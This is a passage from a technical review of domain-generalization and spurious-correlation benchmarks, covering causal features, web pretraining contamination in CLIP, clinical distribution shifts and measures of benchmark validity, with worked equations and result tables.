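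The tasks are not a random sample either. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also reports results for a task about home-equity loans that is not among the 16. On the loans task, CatBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, falls from 72.7% ID to 58.2% OOD. On the food stamps task, which is among the 16, it falls only from 84.9% to 82.5%. A method meant to be robust to changes in the labels scores 74.5% ID on the loans task but 43.1% OOD. The two methods have nearly the same ID accuracy on this task but differ by 15 points OOD. The task would have been interesting to include because this gap may mean that they rely on different features.

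Survey data may also be unusually stable. The census survey uses the same questions in New England as in the rest of the country, while hospitals differ in their equipment, treatments and record-keeping. A low rate of harmful shifts in surveys might not hold for X-rays.

### Stable features that are not causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the shifts in these tests affect the causal features more than the others. They use the measurements of concept shift (a change in how a feature relates to the label) for individual features in Nastl and Hardt's own appendix, and look at the three tasks with the largest gaps: income, voting and public health insurance.

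Nastl and Hardt had classed many of the features that shifted most as causal or arguably causal. These included place of birth and race on the income task, and age and difficulties with vision and cognition on the insurance task. Many non-causal features hardly shifted, so it is unsurprising that models did better with them.

Employer health insurance doesn't cause high income, but it is a sign of a better-paid job in New England as much as elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt found that leaving it out significantly lowered OOD accuracy on the income task. It counts as a core feature under the definition of a well-specified split, which requires a stable relation to the label but not a causal one. A model that uses it may therefore be closer to the invariant classifier than a model restricted to causes.

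So the result is strong evidence against using only known causes as features, but weaker evidence about invariant classifiers, because the full feature set contains stable features that the causal set lacks.

Machlanski and colleagues suggest that causal features shift so much because Nastl and Hardt classed some of them wrongly or because unmeasured variables also affect the label. The shift in the insurance task also has a simpler explanation. Its training domain is people without a disability, and its test domain is people with one. The survey counts anyone with serious difficulty seeing, hearing or concentrating as disabled, so nobody in the training data has these difficulties. Three of the eight causal features record these difficulties, so they have only one value in training and a model can't learn their effects.

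A shift in the relation between a single feature and the label also doesn't prove that the feature's causal effect has changed. If older people in a new region are better educated than older people elsewhere, the relation between age and income will look different there, even if the effects of age and education are the same everywhere.

### Flipping the sign

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small synthetic regression, which predicts a number $y$:

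$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ is a list of non-causal features, $a$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are fixed coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. The number $s$ is 1 in training. When $s$ is also 1 in testing, a model that uses all the features predicts better than one that uses only $x$. When $s$ is $-1$ in testing, every non-causal relation reverses, and the model that uses only $x$ predicts better.

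They tested only these two values, but the case in between is easy to calculate. Suppose that $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with mean zero, and let $v$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$. With enough data, the full model learns to predict $ax + \mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ and the causal model learns to predict $ax$. Their mean squared errors in testing are

$$\text{full model: } 1+(1-s)^2v, \qquad \text{causal model: } 1+s^2v.$$

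The causal model wins exactly when $s$ is below one half. The table shows the errors for $v = 1$.

| $s$ in testing | Full model's error | Causal model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no relation) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

As in the Gaussian classification example, a moderate weakening of the correlation is not enough to make $\mathbf{r}$ harmful. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether $\mathbf{r}$ is causal. If $\mathbf{r}$ were a second set of causes whose effects reversed in the new domain, the equation would be the same and relying on them would still be a mistake.

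Nastl and Hardt reached a similar conclusion from their own simulations, in which they shifted one part of a causal system at a time by increasing amounts. Using every feature gave the best OOD accuracy except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features. The two groups therefore agree on what would make causal features perform better, but disagree about what to expect from a new dataset.

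### Who has the burden of proof?

Machlanski and colleagues explain well why the causal features performed worse, but they don't show that harmful shifts are common. Many of the non-causal features in the three tasks they examined were stable, which suggests the opposite. But they chose the tasks with the largest gaps, where one would expect non-causal features to be most reliable, so the other 13 tasks could differ. They also accept that a non-causal relation can be stable across all the environments in a study and still fail elsewhere.

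Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict causal theory, which guarantees that a model based on all the causes has the smallest worst-case error when the other variables can change by any amount. They doubt that shifts in data like theirs are ever that extreme, and they think supporters of causal methods should provide real datasets where these methods succeed.

They also offer a reason to expect the full set of features to do well. Domains are positive reweightings of one another when the same cases occur in each but in different proportions. If the weights depend only on the features, the best classifier in one such domain is the best in all of them. For example, if 70% of people with a certain set of survey answers have a high income, doubling the number of such people does not change the best prediction for them.

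But the argument fails when the weights also depend on the label. Every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in every standard ColoredMNIST domain, so these domains are also positive reweightings of one another. Yet the best classifier in training gets 10% accuracy in the test domain. The argument applies to a real shift if the new domain only has a different mix of people, but not if similar people also have different outcomes there.

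### Evidence from hospitals

A new location does not always shift the distribution much. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted deaths in hospital from US intensive-care records. They held out the South for testing because its patients seemed the most distinctive. An ERM model trained in the other regions had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained in the South itself. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not OOD. However, the other regions supplied more patients (18,007 against 10,827), and the extra training data could have hidden a small amount of harm.

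A pneumonia classifier trained on two US collections of chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.718 on a collection from a hospital outside the US, while a classifier trained on that hospital's own images reached 0.841. The comparison doesn't identify the cause of the gap, which could be a shortcut, different patients or different labelling habits.

Zhang and colleagues added a shortcut feature to the intensive-care data to see what effect it would have. The feature was a copy of the label with some values flipped, and it agreed with the label only 10% of the time in the South. The table shows AUCs in the South with hyperparameters chosen using the training regions.

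| Feature's average agreement with the label in training | ERM | Best of seven specialized methods |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

Without the added feature, ERM scored 0.879. A strong shortcut that reverses therefore sharply lowers performance, and the specialized methods recover only a little of the loss. A shortcut that was uninformative on average does almost no harm, even though it is just as misleading in the South.

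Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment, using a kind of sampling bias that could arise unintentionally. They removed images from the X-ray collections until pneumonia was ten times as common in men as in women in one training collection (20% against 2%), about three times as common in the other, and equally common in men and women in the test collection. The ERM classifier's AUC fell from 0.718 with the original collections to 0.640, although it did not receive the patient's sex as an input. Part of the drop may come from having fewer training images.

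Changes within one hospital can matter as much as a move to another hospital. Nastl and Hardt describe models trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 that became significantly worse when the hospital replaced its records system in 2008. Performance fell much less when researchers first grouped the raw measurements into expert-chosen clinical concepts. Nastl and Hardt say this could support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation is that the grouping kept measurements of the same quantity together when the new system recorded them differently.

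None of these cases establishes both that a model used a particular shortcut and that the shortcut caused a loss in ordinary use. Kina and Petersen's chest tube experiment comes close, but they chose what share of patients had tubes, so it shows how bad the failure can be, not how often it happens.

Auditors can also easily blame the wrong feature. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where a marker in the corner of the X-ray happens to be correlated with pneumonia. A model that uses only the lungs will then predict pneumonia more often on images with the marker, and an auditor who checks only correlations will wrongly conclude that the model uses the marker.

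Janizek and colleagues tested this with artificial images whose spurious feature had opposite relations to the label in training and in the audit. Across 60 trials, a method that used only correlations found the correct direction of the feature's effect 18% of the time. Their own method, which examines the model's internal activations and gradients, was correct 92% of the time. Editing the feature out of an image and checking whether the prediction changes would be more direct than either method.

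### When a correlation holds on average

The view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate makes some commercial sense. A single model sold to many hospitals can make fewer errors overall by using a correlation that fails at a few hospitals.

For example, suppose that using chest tubes as a feature raises accuracy by 3 points at 18 hospitals and lowers it by 20 points at two others. If the hospitals are equally large, average accuracy rises by 0.7 points, but patients at the two hospitals are much worse off, and the average doesn't show this. Knowing which hospitals they are would help even someone who cares only about the average, because using the feature only at the other 18 would raise it by 2.7 points.

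The choice of score can change which method looks best. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports that its method was competitive on average across domains but had the highest accuracy on the worst domain. The paper calls for more real datasets that test the worst case.

The people who get worse predictions may also be spread across every domain. Janizek and colleagues describe an earlier finding that GPT-4o, an older multimodal model, classified skin lesions about equally well on lighter and darker skin. Adding worked examples to the prompt made it better on darker skin and worse on lighter skin, so its average performance over all patients could have stayed the same.

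A correlation can hold at every hospital in a dataset and still be dangerous. Nastl and Hardt recall a 1990s project that used records from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death in these records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Holding out one hospital would not have exposed the problem if that hospital followed the same policy. The correlation would fail only when doctors acted on the prediction and sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

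## What happens to the split when a model is pretrained on web data?

The definition of a well-specified split assumes that models learn only from the benchmark's training domains. Most current image and language models have also learned from a large part of the web, which may include data like the test domain. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million captioned images, which probably included many cartoons and sketches like those in PACS.

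CLIP can also classify images without training on the benchmark, which is called zero-shot classification. It represents images and text as points in the same space, so it can compare a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the closest. CLIP's pretraining data may include images like the benchmark's "OOD" images but none like the "ID" images.

### Learning from two distributions

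ColoredMNIST shows how pretraining affects the definition. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while shape agrees in 75% of both. Suppose that a model also learns from pretraining images, and that a share $w$ of all the images it learns from have the test domain's reversed colours. If the rest are like the benchmark's training images, colour's overall agreement with the label is

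$$0.85(1-w)+0.10w = 0.85-0.75w.$$

This is below 75% when $w$ is above 13.3%. The best classifier on the combined data then predicts from shape, provided that it can't tell the domains apart. Its accuracy on the test domain is 75%, the same as the invariant classifier's, so the split no longer distinguishes the two, although the benchmark hasn't changed.

If an image reveals its domain, as a scan might reveal which hospital's scanner took it, the best classifier on the combined data can use colour one way in the training domain and the opposite way in the test domain. It scores 85% in the training domain and 90% in the test domain, beating the invariant classifier in both, although it relies on colour for every image. In a third domain with random colours, it would score only 50% if it kept using colour. A pretrained model's high OOD score therefore does not prove that it ignores the spurious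 feature.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to testing vision-language models. Outside researchers often can't check what was in the pretraining data, and the boundary between ID and OOD is ill-defined because the models have no fixed list of categories. The benchmark defines OOD images by what the models have probably learned poorly, rather than by categories they have never seen. Such an image might show an object unrelated to the main subject or one in an unusual form. Ten leading models did worse on these images. But an object in the corner of a picture can be hard to recognize without any misleading feature, so this definition doesn't separate spurious correlations from difficulty.

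### Labels from ImageNet

The problem predates CLIP, since the standard DomainBed network starts from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photos, which resemble some of the test domains. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by comparing linear probing with fine-tuning. Linear probing changes only the last layer, so it relies heavily on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it can learn more from the benchmark's training domains.

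| Test domain | Pretraining | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | With labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | With labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Terra Incognita, average | With labels | 37.6% | 48.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | With labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| OfficeHome, average | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Linear probing matched or beat fine-tuning mostly where the test images resembled ImageNet. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that information about the test domain leaks through the pretrained weights. They recommended training from scratch or pretraining without labels, because linear probing lost its advantage without labeled pretraining.

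Another possible explanation for that last result is that features learned without labels are harder for a single layer to use, whatever the test domain. The low accuracy of linear probing with MoCo-v2 fits both explanations.

### Removing the drawings from the web

Web data can contain both copies of the test images and different images in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call the presence of different images in the same style domain contamination. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural photos from renditions such as paintings and sketches. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. After an earlier attempt to remove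 images similar to the test sets, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the LAION data.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying only the kind of image, and tested them on sets with images of the wrong style removed.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
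| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because the random images also include many that are neither clearly photos nor clearly renditions. Replacing less than a quarter of the photos more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on photos. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings therefore comes from training on drawings.

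Training a new model for every test domain takes a lot of compute. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to make an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet's styles by training it to represent DomainNet images and random noise in the same way. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.0% on clip art and from 57.2% to 45.5% on sketches, compared with a model given the same additional training without the forgetting step. It also fell from 52.0% to 48.8% on ImageNet, so the forgetting was not confined to the intended styles. A model trained to confuse drawings with noise may also do worse on drawings than a model that has never seen one.

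Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Accuracy tended to be lower on datasets farther from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.756 between distance and accuracy. But this distance measured the unfamiliarity of both the images and the class names. The correlation with accuracy was only −0.099 for images alone and −0.608 for class names alone.

Using newer test data may not help either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on data newer than any of the models and still found evidence that familiarity from pretraining affected their results. But pretraining on data from the same field does not always help. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) pretrained 88 models on one table each and tested them on 107 others. The models did no better on tables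 from the same field as their pretraining table.

Removing contamination makes a test harder without making the split well-specified. A CLIP model trained only on photos may fail on a sketch of a dog just because it has never learned what sketched dogs look like.

### Dividing the test data by alignment

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for images that a particular pretrained model had not learned well. For an image $I$ and a phrase $T$ containing its correct label, they calculated an alignment score from the model's image representation $f_I$ and text representation $f_T$:

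$$\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}.$$

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, measured before any training on the benchmark. Images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, were discarded, as were images with scores above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. The rest were divided at 0.21, where accuracy after fine-tuning began to rise sharply.

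The table shows average accuracies on five DomainBed datasets. CLIPood is a specialized method that keeps the model close to its pretrained weights. The last row shows the results for a reference model also trained on images from the test domain.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% | 30.9 |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 24.1 |
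| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and struggle to learn new general features. But the reference model also loses 15.2 points, so the drop is partly because the poorly aligned images are harder. The labelled object in these images is often small, such as a car in front of a historic building.

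The results also vary a lot by dataset. On OfficeHome, CLIPood falls from 90.9% to 63.9%, but the reference model falls from 88.5% to 61.9%, so difficulty can explain the whole drop. On Terra Incognita, CLIPood falls from 63.5% to 19.9%, while the reference model falls only from 93.4% to 83.2%. The Terra Incognita result is much stronger evidence that CLIPood fails to learn something learnable from the images.

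A low alignment score means that the model doesn't connect the image with its label. The reason could be a small object, an unfamiliar style or a misleading background. The score does not show whether the model saw similar images in pretraining. When Teterwak and colleagues found each test image's closest match in LAION, the similarity between the two images predicted accuracy only weakly.

Pretraining also changes how ERM compares with other methods. On the undivided datasets, CLIPood scored 78.1% and ERM 65.5%, a much larger gap than in the original DomainBed comparison. Zero-shot CLIP scored 71.5% without using the benchmark's training data, so ordinary training on the "ID" domains lowered accuracy on the "OOD" ones by 6 points. A method can therefore outperform ERM just by preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining.

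### Zero-shot models on the OODSelect subsets

Salaudeen and colleagues found no negative correlation between zero-shot vision-language models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the OODSelect subsets. The weakest correlations were 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the models are robust to spurious correlations. The models were not explicitly trained on either set of images, so both could be OOD. If the public datasets were in their pretraining data, both sets would instead be ID. Either way, the correlation is no longer between performance on familiar data and performance on unfamiliar data.

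The correlation can be high even if the models are bad at the task. Suppose 60% of the X-rays in both sets have an abnormal finding, and every model guesses at random, but some answer "finding" more often than others. Each model's accuracy will be between 40% and 60% and, apart from chance variation, the same on both sets, so the correlation will be close to 1.

### Changing one feature at a time

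Researchers can still test whether a pretrained model relies on a particular feature, but the comparison has to isolate that feature. This is difficult with natural photos, as in CounterAnimals, a benchmark for CLIP models. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of photos of 45 kinds of animal, divided into photos with common backgrounds and photos with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do significantly worse on the uncommon backgrounds, which looks like reliance on the background.

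*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that the gap remained for some models even without the background, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors largely to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals.

UrbanCars avoids much of this problem because its images are composites, with each car pasted onto a chosen background next to a chosen object. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and either the background or the object (such as a traffic light or a cow) can point to the wrong answer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 zero-shot models on it. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 0.27. Two models with about 83% ImageNet accuracy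 had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. So a larger model is not reliably better on the worst group, but these results are weak evidence that size does harm.

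In contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing images of a class from images that only contained something associated with it. The results may differ because the measures do. That study used AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the images. Worst-group accuracy also falls if a model predicts "urban" too often, whatever the background.

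Text is easier to edit than photos. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the spurious feature was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the spurious feature was the person's gender.

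In the fine-tuning data, they made one value of the spurious feature appear in 95% of the examples of one class and 5% of the other, then reversed this in the test data. They also edited each test example to create one version for each value of the feature, and averaged the model's predictions over these versions. The table shows the average AUCs on the reversed test data.

| Model | Maths, original text | Maths, averaged over edits | Occupation, original text | Occupation, averaged over edits |
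|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.762 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuned with the spurious correlation | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.271 | 0.913 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | – | 0.938 | – |

On the maths task, the models relied heavily on the user's opinion even without fine-tuning, so they must have learned to do this in earlier training rather than from the benchmark's training data. On the occupation task, gender made little difference until fine-tuning introduced the correlation, which the models then used despite their pretraining.

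The size of the effect is unsurprising for a model that fits its training data well. Matton and colleagues make the same independence assumption as in the Waterbirds example, so a feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time again changes an ideal classifier's odds by a factor of 19. If a biography's content alone gives a 90% chance that the person is an attorney, the odds are 9 to 1. If the person's gender was rare among attorneys in the training data, the odds fall to 9 to 19, and the classifier predicts "paralegal" with 68% confidence.

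The models had 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest current models. The same edits would work on those models without knowledge of their pretraining data, but a researcher has to know which feature to edit.

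## Do different benchmarks agree on which method is best?

A method that does well on one well-specified benchmark can fail on another, because each benchmark penalizes reliance only on the correlations that change in its own test domain. UrbanCars, for example, has two spurious features, the background and the object next to the car. Suppose that the car, the background and the object are independent, normally distributed features, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 in training, and that one benchmark reverses only the background's relation to the label while another reverses only the object's.

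| Features the classifier uses | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, background reversed | OOD accuracy, object reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, background and object | 95.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Car and object | 92.1% | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| Car and background | 92.1% | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| Car only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Both splits are well-specified. On the first, the object counts as a core feature because its relation to the label stays the same, so the invariant classifier uses both the car and the object. A method that found this classifier would beat the ID-optimal one by 20 points on the first benchmark and lose to it by 22 points on the second.

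*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports a similar problem in trained networks. On UrbanCars and ImageNet, reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. In the example, dropping the background lowers accuracy from 71.8% to 50.0% even though the relative weights of the car and the object stay the same, because less evidence remains to outweigh a misleading object.

### Rankings of 22 methods

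Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, took the worst-group accuracies that other researchers had published for 22 methods on SubpopBench, a collection of benchmarks in which some groups are rare. They calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks.

Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. They were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photos of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water or dim light. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on data with balanced groups, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on both benchmarks, so they were not bunched near a ceiling.

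A change of winner can mean very little, though. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds, scoring 87.0% to 86.7% for simple reweighting of the groups. On Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds they built with urban and rural backgrounds, reweighting beat LISA by 90.5% to 88.5%. If near-copies can have different winners, only larger changes, like DFR's fall from first to second last, are good evidence that two benchmarks measure different things.

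### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. **ERM failure.** A network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracies across groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
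3. **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the same idea to 56 AI benchmarks.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one network with ERM and another with a loss that weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare how probable each network considers the correct labels $Y$ of the images $X$ in the worst test group:

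$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{reweighted network})}{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{ERM network})}.$$

If the ERM network gave the correct label for an image a probability of 20% and the reweighted network gave it 75%, $K$ for that image would be 1.32. A high value means that the spurious correlation makes the task much harder. $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds and rose when they added noise to the birds. The statistical association between background and label stayed the same, so a measure based only on that association would not have changed in either case.

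They score a benchmark's convergent validity by how steeply its correlation with the other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows. The table gives the results for nine of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
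| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which is meant to test reliance on backgrounds, fails all three requirements. SubpopBench has no background labels for it, so methods that need groups have to use the classes as groups. The failure may come from the missing labels rather than the images. Animals vs. Plants fails only on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built it as a control. Its photos come from Asia and Europe, but the region is too hard to recognize to be a useful shortcut.

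MultiNLI also fails only on convergent validity. Its task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the spurious feature. This result is less certain because Bell and colleagues say that values of $K$ from image networks and text networks are not comparable. Only two of the benchmarks contain text, so MultiNLI's slope must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks.

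The boundaries between passing and failing are also somewhat arbitrary. Bell and colleagues pass Animals vs. Plants on discriminative power with 2.96 and fail ImageNetBG with 2.16, but they give no cut-off. Waterbirds and Citybirds share the highest convergent validity, partly because the comparison includes both and they are near-copies of each other.

### Valid but misspecified, and the reverse

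$K$ is close to a direct test of whether a split is well-specified. In the earlier Waterbirds example, the ideal classifier for equally weighted groups ignores the background, so it is the invariant classifier. $K$ therefore compares trained versions of the two classifiers in the definition, but uses the probability they assign to the correct labels instead of their accuracy. These measures can differ, since an ERM network that is very confident in its mistakes raises $K$ without making more mistakes.

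A benchmark can meet all three requirements and still be misspecified, because none of them requires $K$ to be positive. NICO++ may be an example. ERM's accuracy on it varies considerably between groups (standard deviation 11.14), and Bell and colleagues treat it as valid when they advise on choosing a method. But its $K$ is −0.47, so the reweighted network did worse than ERM on the worst group.

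One possible reason is that some groups are harder to classify. If half of a benchmark's images were blurry, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the ID-optimal classifier would score 16 points lower on the blurry group than on the sharp one, but it would still beat the invariant classifier on both.

A well-specified benchmark can also fail the requirements. On the one-to-one version of Spawrious, a classifier that predicted breed from the background alone would score zero on all four breeds. The standard deviation of its accuracies would then be zero, so the benchmark would not meet the ERM failure requirement.

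A benchmark can lack discriminative power because no method works on it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't expect it in practice. Yet in DomainBed's ColoredMNIST runs with training-domain tuning, ERM and the specialized methods scored nearly the same, far below what an ideal invariant classifier would score. Changing which other benchmarks are in the comparison can also change a benchmark's convergent validity, but not whether its split is well-specified.

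### Choosing the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. They compared it with using the method with the highest average over all benchmarks (Group DRO) or over only the valid ones (ReSample, which draws equally from every group).

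Choosing the method that did best on the closest benchmark gave the highest worst-group accuracy on four datasets and tied for the highest on a fifth. Across all eight datasets, this rule averaged 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for Group DRO and 72.3% for ReSample. ReSample's lead comes from MetaShift, where it scored 80.0%, while the best method from the closest benchmark, ColoredMNIST, scored 72.3%. Without MetaShift, choosing by the closest benchmark would have the highest average. Eight datasets are too few to settle which rule is better. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, which many new datasets lack.

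Similarity can also be measured on more than one scale. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to recommend one of five methods from a dataset's size, the strength of its spurious correlation and a few other properties. They made hundreds of training examples for the network by resampling CelebA to create different shifts.

On new CelebA tasks, 75% of the network's recommendations had a worst-group error within 5 points of the best method's. For a selector that used only the most similar earlier tasks, much like the closest-benchmark rule, the figure was 39%. Their average errors were closer, at 47.7% for the network and 49.3% for the similarity rule. Always undersampling the larger groups gave 49.8%, always using ERM gave 57.8%, and a perfect choice of method would have given 44.9%. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore came from simply using a reasonable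 method, and matching the method to the dataset added a little more.

### New inputs and changed correlations

Rankings may also differ because benchmarks contain different kinds of shift. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two. In a diversity shift, the test data have features that never appear in training, such as the lines of a sketch when all the training images are photos. In a correlation shift, the features appear in both domains but their relation to the label changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction.

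Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $z$ a value of the features that do not determine the label. Let $S$ contain the values that occur in only one of the two domains, and $T$ the values that occur in both. The measures are

$$D_{div}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$
$$D_{cor}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives less weight to features that are rare in either domain.

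In ColoredMNIST, the same two colours occur in both domains, so the diversity shift is zero. Colour's agreement with the label falls from 85% to 10%, so for either colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.75. The correlation shift is therefore $\frac12\times(0.75+0.75)=0.75$.

Correlation shift measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't be used to tell whether a split is well-specified. ColoredMNIST becomes well-specified when colour's agreement with the label falls from 85% to below 75%, a correlation shift of just over 0.10. If agreement rose from 85% to 100%, the correlation shift would be larger, at 0.15, but predicting from colour would work better than before.

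Nobody knows the relevant features of real images in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which domain an image and its label came from. They then estimate how common each value of the network's internal features is in each domain. The table shows the original estimates from *OoD-Bench* and the recalibrated ones published later with its code.

| Dataset | Diversity shift, original | Correlation shift, original | Diversity shift, recalibrated | Correlation shift, recalibrated |
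|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (modified) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

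The estimates are rough. The original figure for Camelyon17 is above the maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80, and the figure for ColoredMNIST is well below the exact value of 0.75. But most of the datasets clearly have much more of one kind of shift than the other. PACS, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, where Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line, have large diversity shifts and almost no correlation shift.

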